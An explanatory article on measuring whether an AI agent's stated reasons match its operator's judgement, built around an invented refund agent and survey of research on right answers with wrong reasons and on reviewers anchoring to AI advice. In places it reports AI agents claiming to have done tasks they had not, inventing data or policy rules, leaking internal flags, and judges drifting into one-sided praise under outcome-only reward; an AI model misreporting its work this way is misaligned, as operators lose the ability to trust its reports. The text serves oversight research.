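# Measuring whether an AI agent's stated reasons match its operator's judgement over time

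## The agent, the operator and the two things compared

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for someone, such as deciding whether to approve a request or changing a file. The operator is the person who is responsible for the agent and whose judgement it should follow. Most current agents run on large language models, so they can explain each action in ordinary sentences. The reasons an agent gives the operator for an action are its stated rationale. The operator can compare both the action and the stated rationale with their own judgement.

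Outcome agreement is the share of cases in which the agent did what the operator would have done. Rationale agreement is the general name for measures of how well the agent's stated reasons match the operator's. Outcome agreement may hold steady while rationale agreement falls, and detecting this is the main purpose of measuring rationale agreement.

### What the agent does and what it writes

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it observes, reasons, acts (often by calling a software tool) and observes the result. A typical example is the retail agent in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), which receives the store's policy, descriptions of 16 tools and the conversation so far. At each turn, it either calls a tool or writes to the customer.

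The running example is a refund agent at an invented shop. It reads a request, looks up the order, then approves the refund, denies it or escalates it to a member of staff, and gives its reasons. Here, "action" means this decision and excludes the order lookup, because the decision is what the operator cares about. Researchers test agents on very similar work. Of the 132 customer-service cases in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), 71 call for approval or refusal by rule and 34 for escalation. The agents in *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) are even closer to the example. They handle return requests under Amazon's public return policy, and when they resolve a request, they produce both an outcome and a reason for it.

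Rationale agreement concerns the stated rationale, which the agent writes for the operator, and not the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Recent reasoning models mark the chain of thought off from the final answer, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript in which a refund agent notes in its planning text that the customer's profile has disqualifying factors, and that the reply should mention a specialized review without revealing the internal flags. The agent's reply did reveal them. One refund can therefore produce a chain of thought, a message to the customer and a rationale for the operator, each with different contents.

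A model produces its chain of thought before the answer and conditions the answer on it, so the text can be a cause of the answer, as *CRAFT* (2026) points out, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. But this doesn't establish that the chain of thought gives the model's real reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies cases in which a model has settled on its answer before the chain of thought begins. A chain of thought may also help a model reach correct answers without faithfully recording how it reached them, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) starts from this gap.

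### Six months of refunds

The figures in the refund example are illustrative. In the first month, the operator samples 200 requests and records a decision and a main reason for each before opening the agent's file. The operator's and agent's decisions match in 180 cases (90%), and their main reasons also match in 144 of those 180 (80%). The operator repeats the exercise in month six. The decisions again match in 180 of 200 cases, but the main reasons match in only 117 of those 180 (65%).

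The percentages for reasons cover only the 180 requests on which the decisions agreed. The agent reached the operator's decision for a different main reason 36 times in the first month and 63 times in the sixth.

These figures measure rationale match, the overlap between the agent's reasons and the reasons the operator recorded before seeing them. Endorsement is the operator's acceptance of the agent's reasons after reading them. It is a different quantity because people may well accept a reason they would never have thought of. The term "rationale agreement" covers both.

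The scorer, who may be a person or a model, first splits each explanation into atomic reasons, which are separate, checkable considerations. For example, "The kettle arrived cracked and the customer wrote within the return window" contains two atomic reasons. The scorer then decides whether "arrived cracked" and the operator's "broken in transit" amount to the same reason.

The operator can't tell from the figures alone why they fell between month one and month six. One possible cause is reasoning drift, a lasting change in the reasons on which an agent acts, whether or not its actions change. Another is operator drift, a lasting change in the operator's own standards or attention. For example, after a run of fraud the operator may now look at a customer's history before anything else. The shop may also have begun to sell goods that break in new ways, or the scorer may have grown stricter.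 Anchor cases, a fixed set of cases that the agent and the operator both judge again at intervals, help to tell these causes apart.

### Four possible cases

For any one request the action may be the same or different, and so may the main reason. That gives four combinations.

| Action | Main reason | Illustrative refund | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A kettle arrives cracked. Both approve because it arrived damaged. | Nothing on this request calls for a closer look. |
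| Same | Different | Headphones come back after the return window. Both deny: the operator because of the date, the agent because this customer returns a lot. | The decisions may part when a first-time customer is late, or a frequent returner is on time. |
| Different | Same | A jacket comes back with a faint mark on the collar. Both doubt that it is unworn. The operator escalates and the agent denies. | Both look at the same fact and draw the line in different places. A clearer instruction may be enough. |
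| Different | Different | A customer reports a missing parcel. The agent approves because of the customer's long record; the operator denies because the courier holds a signature. | An ordinary disagreement, which outcome agreement catches without help. |

Outcome agreement misses cases like the headphones. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gives a real one from a test of moral judgement. A driver is asked whether he shouldn't pay cash at the toll booth, and he answers no, because he stole the car. Three human annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong, which is a judgement about the theft.

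Such cases seem to be common when there are few possible answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models chose the better of two responses and wrote a critique to go with the choice. The rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a much smaller model. These are older models, and current ones may do better. The mismatch was extremely rare in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that a maths problem has so many possible solutions that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. A refund agent has only three decisions to choose from, so its task is much more like choosing between two responses than solving a maths problem.

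The same experiments almost never produced a wrong choice with a sound critique, but that finding probably doesn't carry over to refunds, so cases like the jacket may not be rare there. A judge who sees exactly why one response is worse is unlikely to prefer it, but two people who see the same faint mark on a collar can easily disagree about whether the jacket is unused. The Amazon policy that Borkakoty and colleagues use requires items to be in "unused condition" but doesn't specify what that means for a particular item.

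### Whether a reason is shared, correct or causal

In the kettle example, the agent approves the refund and writes that the kettle arrived damaged. We can ask three questions about this reason: whether the operator shares it, whether it is correct (the kettle did arrive damaged and the shop's policy grants refunds for damage), and whether it caused the approval. People often confuse these questions, and comparing the reason with the operator's notes answers only the first.

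An agent's stated reason can match the operator's without being correct, and it can be correct or match without having led to the decision. Agent and operator may both rely on the old return window after the shop shortened it last week, in which case they share a wrong reason. The agent may also find a courier's damage report that the operator overlooked. Its reason is then correct but counts as a mismatch, so the agent may have had the better reason in some of the 63 mismatches in month six. In a third case, the agent may approve any request that comes with a photograph and write "arrived damaged" because photographs usually go with damage. That reason is shared and correct, but it played no part in the decision.

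A refund request may not have a single correct answer. Borkakoty and colleagues built 40 return tasks around ambiguous policy clauses, so that more than one outcome was defensible, and tested four models on 400 scenarios based on them. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the scenarios. Human annotators who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially. When a policy is this ambiguous, the operator's judgement serves as the standard because the operator is accountable for the result, even though that judgement may not be correct.

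Most philosophers begin with a related distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. They separate normative reasons, which favour or justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour the action and is guided by. A reason doesn't become either type just because an operator shares it.

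The established terms in research on AI explanations are plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that plausibility also doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct. Both forms of rationale agreement concern plausibility rather than faithfulness.

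Collecting more judgements from the operator won't turn this comparison into a measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they wouldn't need the explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and would make better decisions with the highlights, although none of the highlights reflected how the model worked. An operator who notices that good refund decisions tend to come with sensible rationales could be in the same position.

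The causal question is hard partly because many reasons fit any one action. *Recon* (2026) gives the example of someone ordering orange juice. Thirst and a liking for orange juice are both consistent with the order, but only the liking explains why the person didn't order water. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. For the kettle, one proxy would be to remove the damage from the request and check whether the agent still approves it. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat the result as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a strictly faithful one will probably never be found.

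### Where the practice comes from

The practice grew partly out of two studies on Frogger, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog between moving cars and across floating logs. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues had 60 people play the game and explain their moves aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after each move, software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. The researchers then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these moves and explanations to write a rationale for any move. One version of the network received only a seven-by-seven window around the frog as input, while the other received the whole board.

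In the first study, 128 people watched clips of five moves. Each move came with three rationales: the network's, a random one from the players' explanations, and the human explanation that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. The participants rated each rationale on whether it gave them confidence in the character, looked human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four counts and lower than the best human ones. In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two versions of the network and clearly preferred the whole-board rationales. Of these participants, 48 had more confidence in the agent that gave whole-board rationales, and 15 had more confidence in the other version. One participant in the first study described the test as "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?",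 which is nearly the same question the operator has about the refund agent.

Human players chose the moves in the clips, and the network wrote its explanations afterwards. Its rationales, however highly people rated them, could not have caused the moves. Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as justifying an action in the way a person might have reasoned about it, and they openly say that it need not reveal how the agent decided.

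The Frogger participants read first and judged afterwards, so their judgements were a form of endorsement. The closest existing measures to rationale match are in benchmarks. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathers seven datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer, and scores models on how closely their chosen passages agree with the human ones. It scores faithfulness separately, because agreement with people doesn't establish what a model relied on.

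*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' written reasons with a human expert's. In one example, two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, choose between two sets of advertisements, and both pick the set the expert preferred. The expert gave four reasons, including that the rejected advertisements left out the product's name and exceeded the 100-character limit. o3's reasons matched three of the four, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised the emoji in the winning set and cited that set's "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking the length of either set.

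None of these studies follows one agent and one responsible person over months. Ehsan and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, since each participant encountered the system only once.

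## Why agreement on outcomes does not show agreement on reasons

A record of past decisions is almost always consistent with several rules. The operator can't tell which one the agent follows until a case arises where those rules lead to different decisions, and by then the agent may already be turning away the wrong customers.

### Two rules with nearly the same record

Suppose the operator's rule is "deny if the return window has closed", the agent's rule is "deny if the account is new", and nobody escalates anything. These rules used to give nearly the same decisions, because regular customers knew the deadline and first-time buyers often missed it. Then the shop runs a promotion that brings in many new customers. The emails state the deadline in large type, so most of these customers return items on time. The figures below are illustrative.

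| Type of request | Operator's rule | Agent's rule | Past cases | Cases during the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, new account | Deny | Deny | 12 | 10 |
| On time, established account | Approve | Approve | 83 | 50 |
| Late, established account | Deny | Approve | 3 | 2 |
| On time, new account | Approve | Deny | 2 | 38 |

The two rules give the same decision on 95 of the 100 past cases but on only 60 of the 100 cases during the promotion, although neither rule changed. If both sides apply their rules without mistakes, outcome agreement is the share of cases on which the rules give the same decision, so it depends on the mix of cases as much as on the rules. A shop that has had few on-time returns from new customers will show high outcome agreement almost regardless of how the agent treats those returns.

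Even a careful operator could miss the five differing cases in the record. If 5% of cases differ, a random sample of 20 from a long record will contain none of them about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the operator would have to sample 59 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A differing case is also easy to dismiss when it turns up. In the running example, the operator and the agent already disagree on 20 of 200 requests, so one more late return from a regular customer wouldn't stand out.

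Even if an agent has matched its operator's decision on every past request, many different rules could have produced those decisions. Suppose a refund depends on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the item is damaged, whether the return is late and whether the account is new. Those facts combine in 32 ways, and a rule assigns "approve" or "deny" to each combination. If past requests covered 20 of the combinations, the other 12 are undecided, and 2¹² = 4,096 different rules fit every past decision. Most of these rules are absurd, but an agent might plausibly have learned a few of them. For example, if new accounts and late returns have usually occurred together, the agent may have learned a rule about new accounts instead of one about late returns.

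In the 12 past requests that were late and came from new accounts, the operator and the agent made the same decision every time but gave different reasons. The operator wrote that the return window had closed, while the agent stated that the account was new. The operator could have seen this mismatch before the promotion, from cases already on file. It also suggests testing the agent next on a new customer who returns something on time. An operator who looks only at decisions could write the same test, but would first have to guess that the age of the account affects the agent's decisions.

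A match would have been less informative. All 12 customers were late, so an agent that denied them because their accounts were new could still have written "the return window has closed".

### How often right answers come with wrong reasons

The refund example shows that matching decisions can hide different reasons, but not how common this is. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, where researchers can mark the answer and the reasoning separately. They usually assess whether the reasoning is sound, not whether an operator shares it. Their results are still relevant because a check on outcomes alone would miss unsound reasoning behind a right answer.

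*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images as well as text, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, reason step by step and choose an answer. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. A physician from the relevant specialty then compared each part of the model's rationale with the journal's own explanation. The rationale was flawed in 35.5% of the questions the model answered correctly, most often in the description of the image (27.2%).

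Some of these flaws were slight. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. The figure also rests on one physician per question. When Jin and colleagues had additional physicians mark 34 of the cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

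Other work on medical questions suggests that bad reasons are much more common behind wrong answers than behind right ones. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 78.3% of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references in 88 of its responses and found fabricated or misrepresented ones in 22 of 44 wrong answers and 7 of 44 right answers, though faulty references are a narrower problem than bad reasoning. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* also found poor explanations behind wrong answers, and describes a right answer that did depend on its stated reason. GPT-4V identified a pulmonary infarction from a sign on an x-ray, then switched its answer to pneumonia when the researchers removed the x-ray.

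How firmly a model holds an answer may not show an operator whether the answer is well founded. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tests this on 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination, with either the real image or a blank one. Models can often work out the diagnosis from the text of such a question alone. When the researchers invented a consensus for a different answer, the model abandoned 94.4% of the answers it had reached with the real image and 98.1% of those it had reached without it. When they only expressed doubt, it abandoned 62.5% and 51.8%, so it was slightly more likely to keep an answer it had reached without the image.

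An agent that gives the same reasons every month may also be giving bad ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something that met a requirement and then to judge whether it did. The models that were more often consistent across the two tasks also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a physician-validated set. This link is observational and holds only between models. Within one model, consistency on a topic didn't predict where the mistakes occurred.

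Mathematics allows a stricter test, because an expert can check whether each step follows. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 olympiad-level problems. Both are open models whose training rewarded correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning with the official solutions available, in three rounds with a different reviewer each time. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. The models answered 117 of the problems correctly (80.1%), but only 58 of those answers (39.7% of all the problems) had sound reasoning behind them. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers, none with sound reasoning.

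This seems to clash with *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, whose experiments found such mismatches extremely rare in mathematics. The difficulty of the problems and the strictness of the marking probably explain much of the difference. One fault the graduate students marked was guessing, where a solution generalises from a few examples and states the answer without proof. Guessing fails as a proof, but it can be quite a good way to find a numerical answer. Some of the "unsound" half may therefore be relevant but incomplete arguments. Both models are also old now, and stronger ones may do better.

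In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) studied 10,734 reasoning traces from three models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Between 50% and 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with flawed reasoning. To take an invented example, a model asked for 15% of 80 might multiply by 0.2 instead of 0.15, get the multiplication wrong as well, and arrive at the correct answer, 12.

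Here, three language models scored each step as right, partly right or wrong (1, 0.5 or 0), and a trace counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. The three agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.657. The cut-off is demanding, since one wrong step in a four-step answer is enough to fail it. Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate of flaws despite being relatively strong, which Advani suggests may be because it wrote longer chains with more chances for error. Although the paper is about agents, the models only answered arithmetic, science and general-knowledge questions and took no actions.

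*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the refund agent. It tested three models as airline and retail service agents on τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks that includes refunds. GPT-5 then checked the transcripts for breaches of procedure, such as actions the policy forbids, false statements about the policy, invented data, and claims to have done things the agent hadn't done. It found at least one breach in about 27% of the successes when GPT-5 was the agent and in up to 78% when Mistral-Large-3 was. A manual review of all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks confirmed about 94% of them.

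The breaches were frequent enough to reverse the ranking of two models. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but Kimi-K2-Thinking had more successes without a breach (27% against 16%). Some breaches involve wrong reasons, as when an agent reaches the right result but cites a rule that doesn't exist. Others, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, have nothing to do with reasons. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their audit can't detect an agent that reaches a correct output through flawed inference. The agent with the new-account rule could pass the audit for months, as long as it quoted the policy accurately.

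### What happens to reasons when only the verdict counts

All of these studies examine existing models. Wang and colleagues instead varied the reward in training and measured the effect on the models' reasons. Each model is a judge that reads a user's request and two responses, lists its reasons in order of importance and predicts which response human experts will prefer. Developers use such judges to score other models during training.

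The researchers trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model in two ways, with nothing different between the two arms except the reward. For each comparison the model wrote eight judgements, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the outcome-only arm, a judgement earned 1 if its verdict matched the human label and 0 if it didn't. In the combined arm, the researchers multiplied this outcome score by a score for the reasons, which rose as the model recovered more of the human experts' reasons and placed them nearer the top of its list. Because the two scores multiply, a right verdict with none of the experts' reasons earned nothing, and neither did excellent reasons with the wrong verdict. (Reward for reasons alone didn't work, because the models began to give verdicts that contradicted their own reasons.)

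Outcome scores during training were nearly identical in the two arms even though the reasons moved in opposite directions, so anyone watching only those scores would have missed the difference.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human reasons recovered, mixed test set | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Share of human reasons recovered, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
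| One-sided praise, as a share of the model's reasons | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |

Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced these figures by matching the reasons and labelling their faults. One-sided praise means praising one response without comparing it with the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. They think this happens because careful checking, such as counting characters against a limit, adds little reward when a surface cue would usually give the same verdict, so training favours the easier cue. Vague claims and comments on style alone also became more common in the outcome-only arm.

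The decline in the outcome-only arm matters most for an operator. The models lost about 16% of their starting score on the mixed test set and about 30% on creative writing, but the decline was not visible in their verdicts. An operator who corrects an agent only when it makes the wrong decision applies similar pressure. The gain in the combined arm is less surprising, because the training rewarded nearly what the test measured. In creative writing, which was outside the training material, the gain was only 0.0141.

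Better evidence for the combined reward comes from two outside benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which score the verdict. The smaller model averaged 76.8% across them after outcome-only training and 82.9% after combined training. The larger model averaged 80.3% and 84.6%. A further model scored 69.08% on a creative-writing test when trained using the larger judge with the combined reward, and 62.00% when trained using the outcome-only version. So the two kinds of judge looked alike during training but performed differently on new material, much as the two refund rules did. Matching the experts' reasons may not fully explain the difference, because the combined reward also gives the model more information about each example than a right-or-wrong signal does, and that alone could improve its verdicts.

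This result carries over only partly to the refund agent, because these models judge texts rather than act, and the experiment measured only what they wrote. In the outcome-only arm, no reward depended directly on the wording of the reasons, so the lists of reasons may have become careless while the process that produced the verdicts stayed much the same.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which is an overstatement. The term usually refers to a model that has goals of its own and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. Such a model needs an aim and some grasp of the training process, and a mismatch of reasons is evidence of neither. A model that praises the winner in stock phrases may just be producing the text that most easily earns the reward.

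### Objections

A shop owner who says that only results matter, because customers want refunds and don't care about an agent's rationale, is mostly right about the cases already decided. The 12 late customers with new accounts got the correct decision, and the agent's odd reason didn't harm them. But the owner also wants good results next month, and a 95% record doesn't guarantee them once the customers change. In some decisions the reason is also part of the result. A customer who hears that the shop denied her refund because her account is new can fairly complain, even if she was late.

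A better objection is that several sound reasons can support one action. Either the damage or the timing would justify refunding a kettle that arrives cracked and is returned within a week. If the operator writes down the damage and the agent cites the return window, neither has made a mistake. All 36 mismatches in the first month could be of this kind. Cao and colleagues found a similar problem in τ-bench, where some task definitions left out legitimate ways of handling a request, so an agent that used one could fail.

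Because some requests have two good reasons for the same decision, a rationale match of 80% doesn't necessarily mean that one in five of the agent's reasons is bad. This is a weaker reason to ignore the fall to 65%, because if the shop keeps getting the same kinds of request, the number with two good reasons should stay about the same, yet mismatches rose from 36 to 63. Two sound reasons can also lead to different decisions later. Damage and timing both justify the refund for this kettle, but only damage would justify one for a kettle that arrived cracked and comes back after two months. For any mismatch, the operator can ask whether the shop is likely to see a case where the two reasons lead to different decisions.

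The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be easier to state from the agent's side.

The agent may reason better than its operator. In the study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that physicians got wrong without reference material, and 7 of the 10 that they got wrong with it. If the refund agent were better than its operator in this way, some mismatches would occur because the agent's reasons were better, and pushing it towards the operator's reasons would make it worse.

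Rationale agreement does not show whose reason is better. A mismatch only identifies a case for the operator to review, and the operator may well accept the agent's reason after reading it.

Judging an agent's reasons is harder when the operator can't tell a good reason from a bad one. In the same study, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more hidden flaws in GPT-4V's rationales (a rank correlation of 0.917), even though all of them had the official explanations. The study had only nine physicians, each in a different specialty, so this result is suggestive at most. But it fits the worry that a weak operator will accept bad reasons and reject good ones, which would make agreement with that operator worth little. Such an operator should rely on outcomes when someone can verify them independently, or ask a more expert colleague to judge the reasons.

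### When outcome checks are enough

Recording and comparing reasons takes time, and some tasks don't need it. If a decision depends on only a few facts, the operator can test every combination. Suppose the cost of return postage depends on the destination and the weight band, and there are ten destinations and four bands. If nothing else can affect the agent's decision, forty tests cover every case, leaving none where a different rule could give a different answer.

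Outcome checks are also enough when the operator verifies every result before it takes effect. If a second program recalculates each refund amount from the order record, the agent can use a strange method without doing harm, because any wrong amount is caught. The problem arises when the operator checks only some outcomes and uses them to predict the rest. Even then, the risk may be acceptable if mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse. Outcome checks alone are poorly suited to deciding whether to refund, because the policy leaves room for judgement and a single promotion can change the mix of customers.

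The operator also has to check the outcome directly rather than rely on the agent's report of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. Language models judging these conversations often missed the failure because confident wording misled them. To confirm a refund, the operator should look for the payment in the shop's payment system.

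## Recording the operator's judgement before the agent's is seen

The 80% and 65% figures in the refund example depend on the operator writing down a decision and a main reason before opening the agent's file. An operator who read the file first would probably report much higher agreement, partly because reading the agent's reasons changes what people write as their own.

### The procedure

Each round of judging has five steps.

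1. Software draws the requests from the month's record.
2. The operator reads the facts the agent had when it decided, without seeing the agent's decision or rationale.
3. The operator records a decision, the reasons for it with the main one marked, and a confidence from 1 to 5. The form then locks.
4. The software shows the agent's decision and rationale beside the operator's own.
5. The operator accepts or rejects the agent's reasons in a separate field.

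The order page usually reveals the agent's answer, because the shop has paid or refused the refund by the time the operator judges the request. A later complaint from the customer may also reveal it. The operator therefore needs a copy of the file as it stood just before the decision, with the returns policy then in force. The copy should include everything the agent could have looked up, because an operator who sees only the pages the agent opened can't notice that it skipped the courier's report. It should leave out the agent's comments on the customer's earlier requests, since they also contain its reasons.

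The operator can open the agent's answer straight after judging each request, or judge all 200 requests first. Opening each answer straight away is quicker because the facts are still fresh. But after reading a hundred rationales, the operator will know what the agent tends to mention and may start to write the same things. Judging requests in batches of 50, and opening the agent's answers after each batch, is a reasonable compromise.

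### Why match and endorsement need separate fields

An operator may endorse an agent's rationale even when it fails on rationale match. In the headphones case, the operator refused because the return was late, but after reading the agent's rationale, they may decide that frequent returns are also a fair reason.

Match can fall while endorsement stays the same. In the first month, 144 of the 180 main reasons (80%) match. If the operator accepts every matching reason, endorsement is at least 80%, and it reaches 100% if they also accept the other 36. In month six, match is 65%, so minimum endorsement falls to 65%, but the maximum is still 100%. If endorsement is 100% in both months, an operator who recorded only endorsement would see no change, even though match fell by fifteen points.

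When the operator accepts a reason that differs from the one they recorded, the agent may have found a good reason the operator missed, such as a damage report at the bottom of the file. The operator may also have accepted a poor reason because it was well written. Or both reasons may be sound, as with the kettle that arrived cracked and was returned on time.

When an operator accepts a reason they hadn't recorded, the form can offer three options: they had it in mind but didn't write it down, they missed it and now prefer it, or they find it tolerable but wouldn't base a decision on it. "Accept" alone could mean any of these. An operator who claims to have missed a reason should also cite the fact in the file and the policy clause that makes it count, so that a colleague can check both without reading the agent's prose.

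### What reading first does to a judgement

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the operator's task. Crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccines and health, using 20 themes such as "Basing decisions on data". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4 and others did not.

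Without suggestions, the human majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, other groups of workers chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The researchers also scored GPT-4's labels against the human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same both times.

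The workers who saw suggestions failed attention checks about as often as the others, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. They also reported more confidence, so the operator should record confidence before seeing the agent's judgement. GPT-4 is an old model, and crowdworkers have little stake in the answer. Schroeder and colleagues accept that people who know the subject may be less influenced by suggestions.

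Experts move too, though perhaps less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared the estimates that pathology experts made alone with those they made after an AI recommendation. It used a form of a standard measure, the weight on advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 50 has given the recommendation a weight of 0.5. The mean weight was 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway towards the recommendation. They did so whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse, and they moved further under time pressure. Researchers found long ago that the timing of advice matters, and *Too Late to Prune* (2026) cites work from 1995 on how much people use advice that comes before or after their own judgement.

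Explanations can make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 people to judge beer reviews or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer each time. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote an argument for every option the AI might pick, so even its wrong recommendations came with plausible arguments.

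Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, participants scored 88% with an explanation of the recommended answer and 89% without one. This kind of explanation raised accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was right, but lowered it when the AI was wrong. The pattern reversed on the book reviews, where participants with explanations did 5% better on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

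Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether changing the procedure could reduce this reliance. In the study, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once. Of the others, some had to decide first and could then revise their choice, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it.

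| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait or click (pooled) | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The decide-first, wait and click designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a busy operator may dislike the blind step too and be tempted to skip it.

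Buçinca and colleagues measured people's final decisions after they had seen the advice. Rationale match uses the operator's initial judgement, which the agent's answer to that request can't have influenced. The case for recording it first therefore doesn't depend on whether deciding first improves final decisions. Endorsement is more exposed to the agent's influence, because people followed bad advice about half the time even in designs meant to make them think.

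Newer work with language models mostly agrees. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources, or inconsistencies in an explanation, made them rely less on wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 crowdworkers overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source. Those who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the evidence more, although this is only an association. The operator should therefore keep the order file open while deciding whether to endorse a rationale.

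Giving the endorsement step to a second model wouldn't remove the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of other models' answers. When plausible explanations were attached, the judges' rejection rate fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by 10.7 to 11.6 points for right ones. Their average accuracy fell by less than two points. On average, the judges became more willing to accept answers without clearly getting better at telling right from wrong.

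A shop can check whether its operator has done the same by mixing decoys in with the agent's real rationales. For some requests, a model writes a rationale for a decision that the policy clearly rules out, and the software shows it in the usual format. The operator knows that decoys exist but not which they are. If the operator accepts many of them, a high endorsement rate for the agent's real rationales is weak evidence that they match the operator's judgement.

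Advice doesn't always change decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots more convincing and more trustworthy than the human advisers, yet donations didn't differ between the groups. People may have firmer views about their own giving than about how to label a stranger's remarks. A refund operator probably has firm views about deadlines and weak ones about whether a mark on a collar counts as wear. The comparison also covers only decisions, so the chatbots could have changed people's reasons without changing what they gave.

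### Code review as it works now

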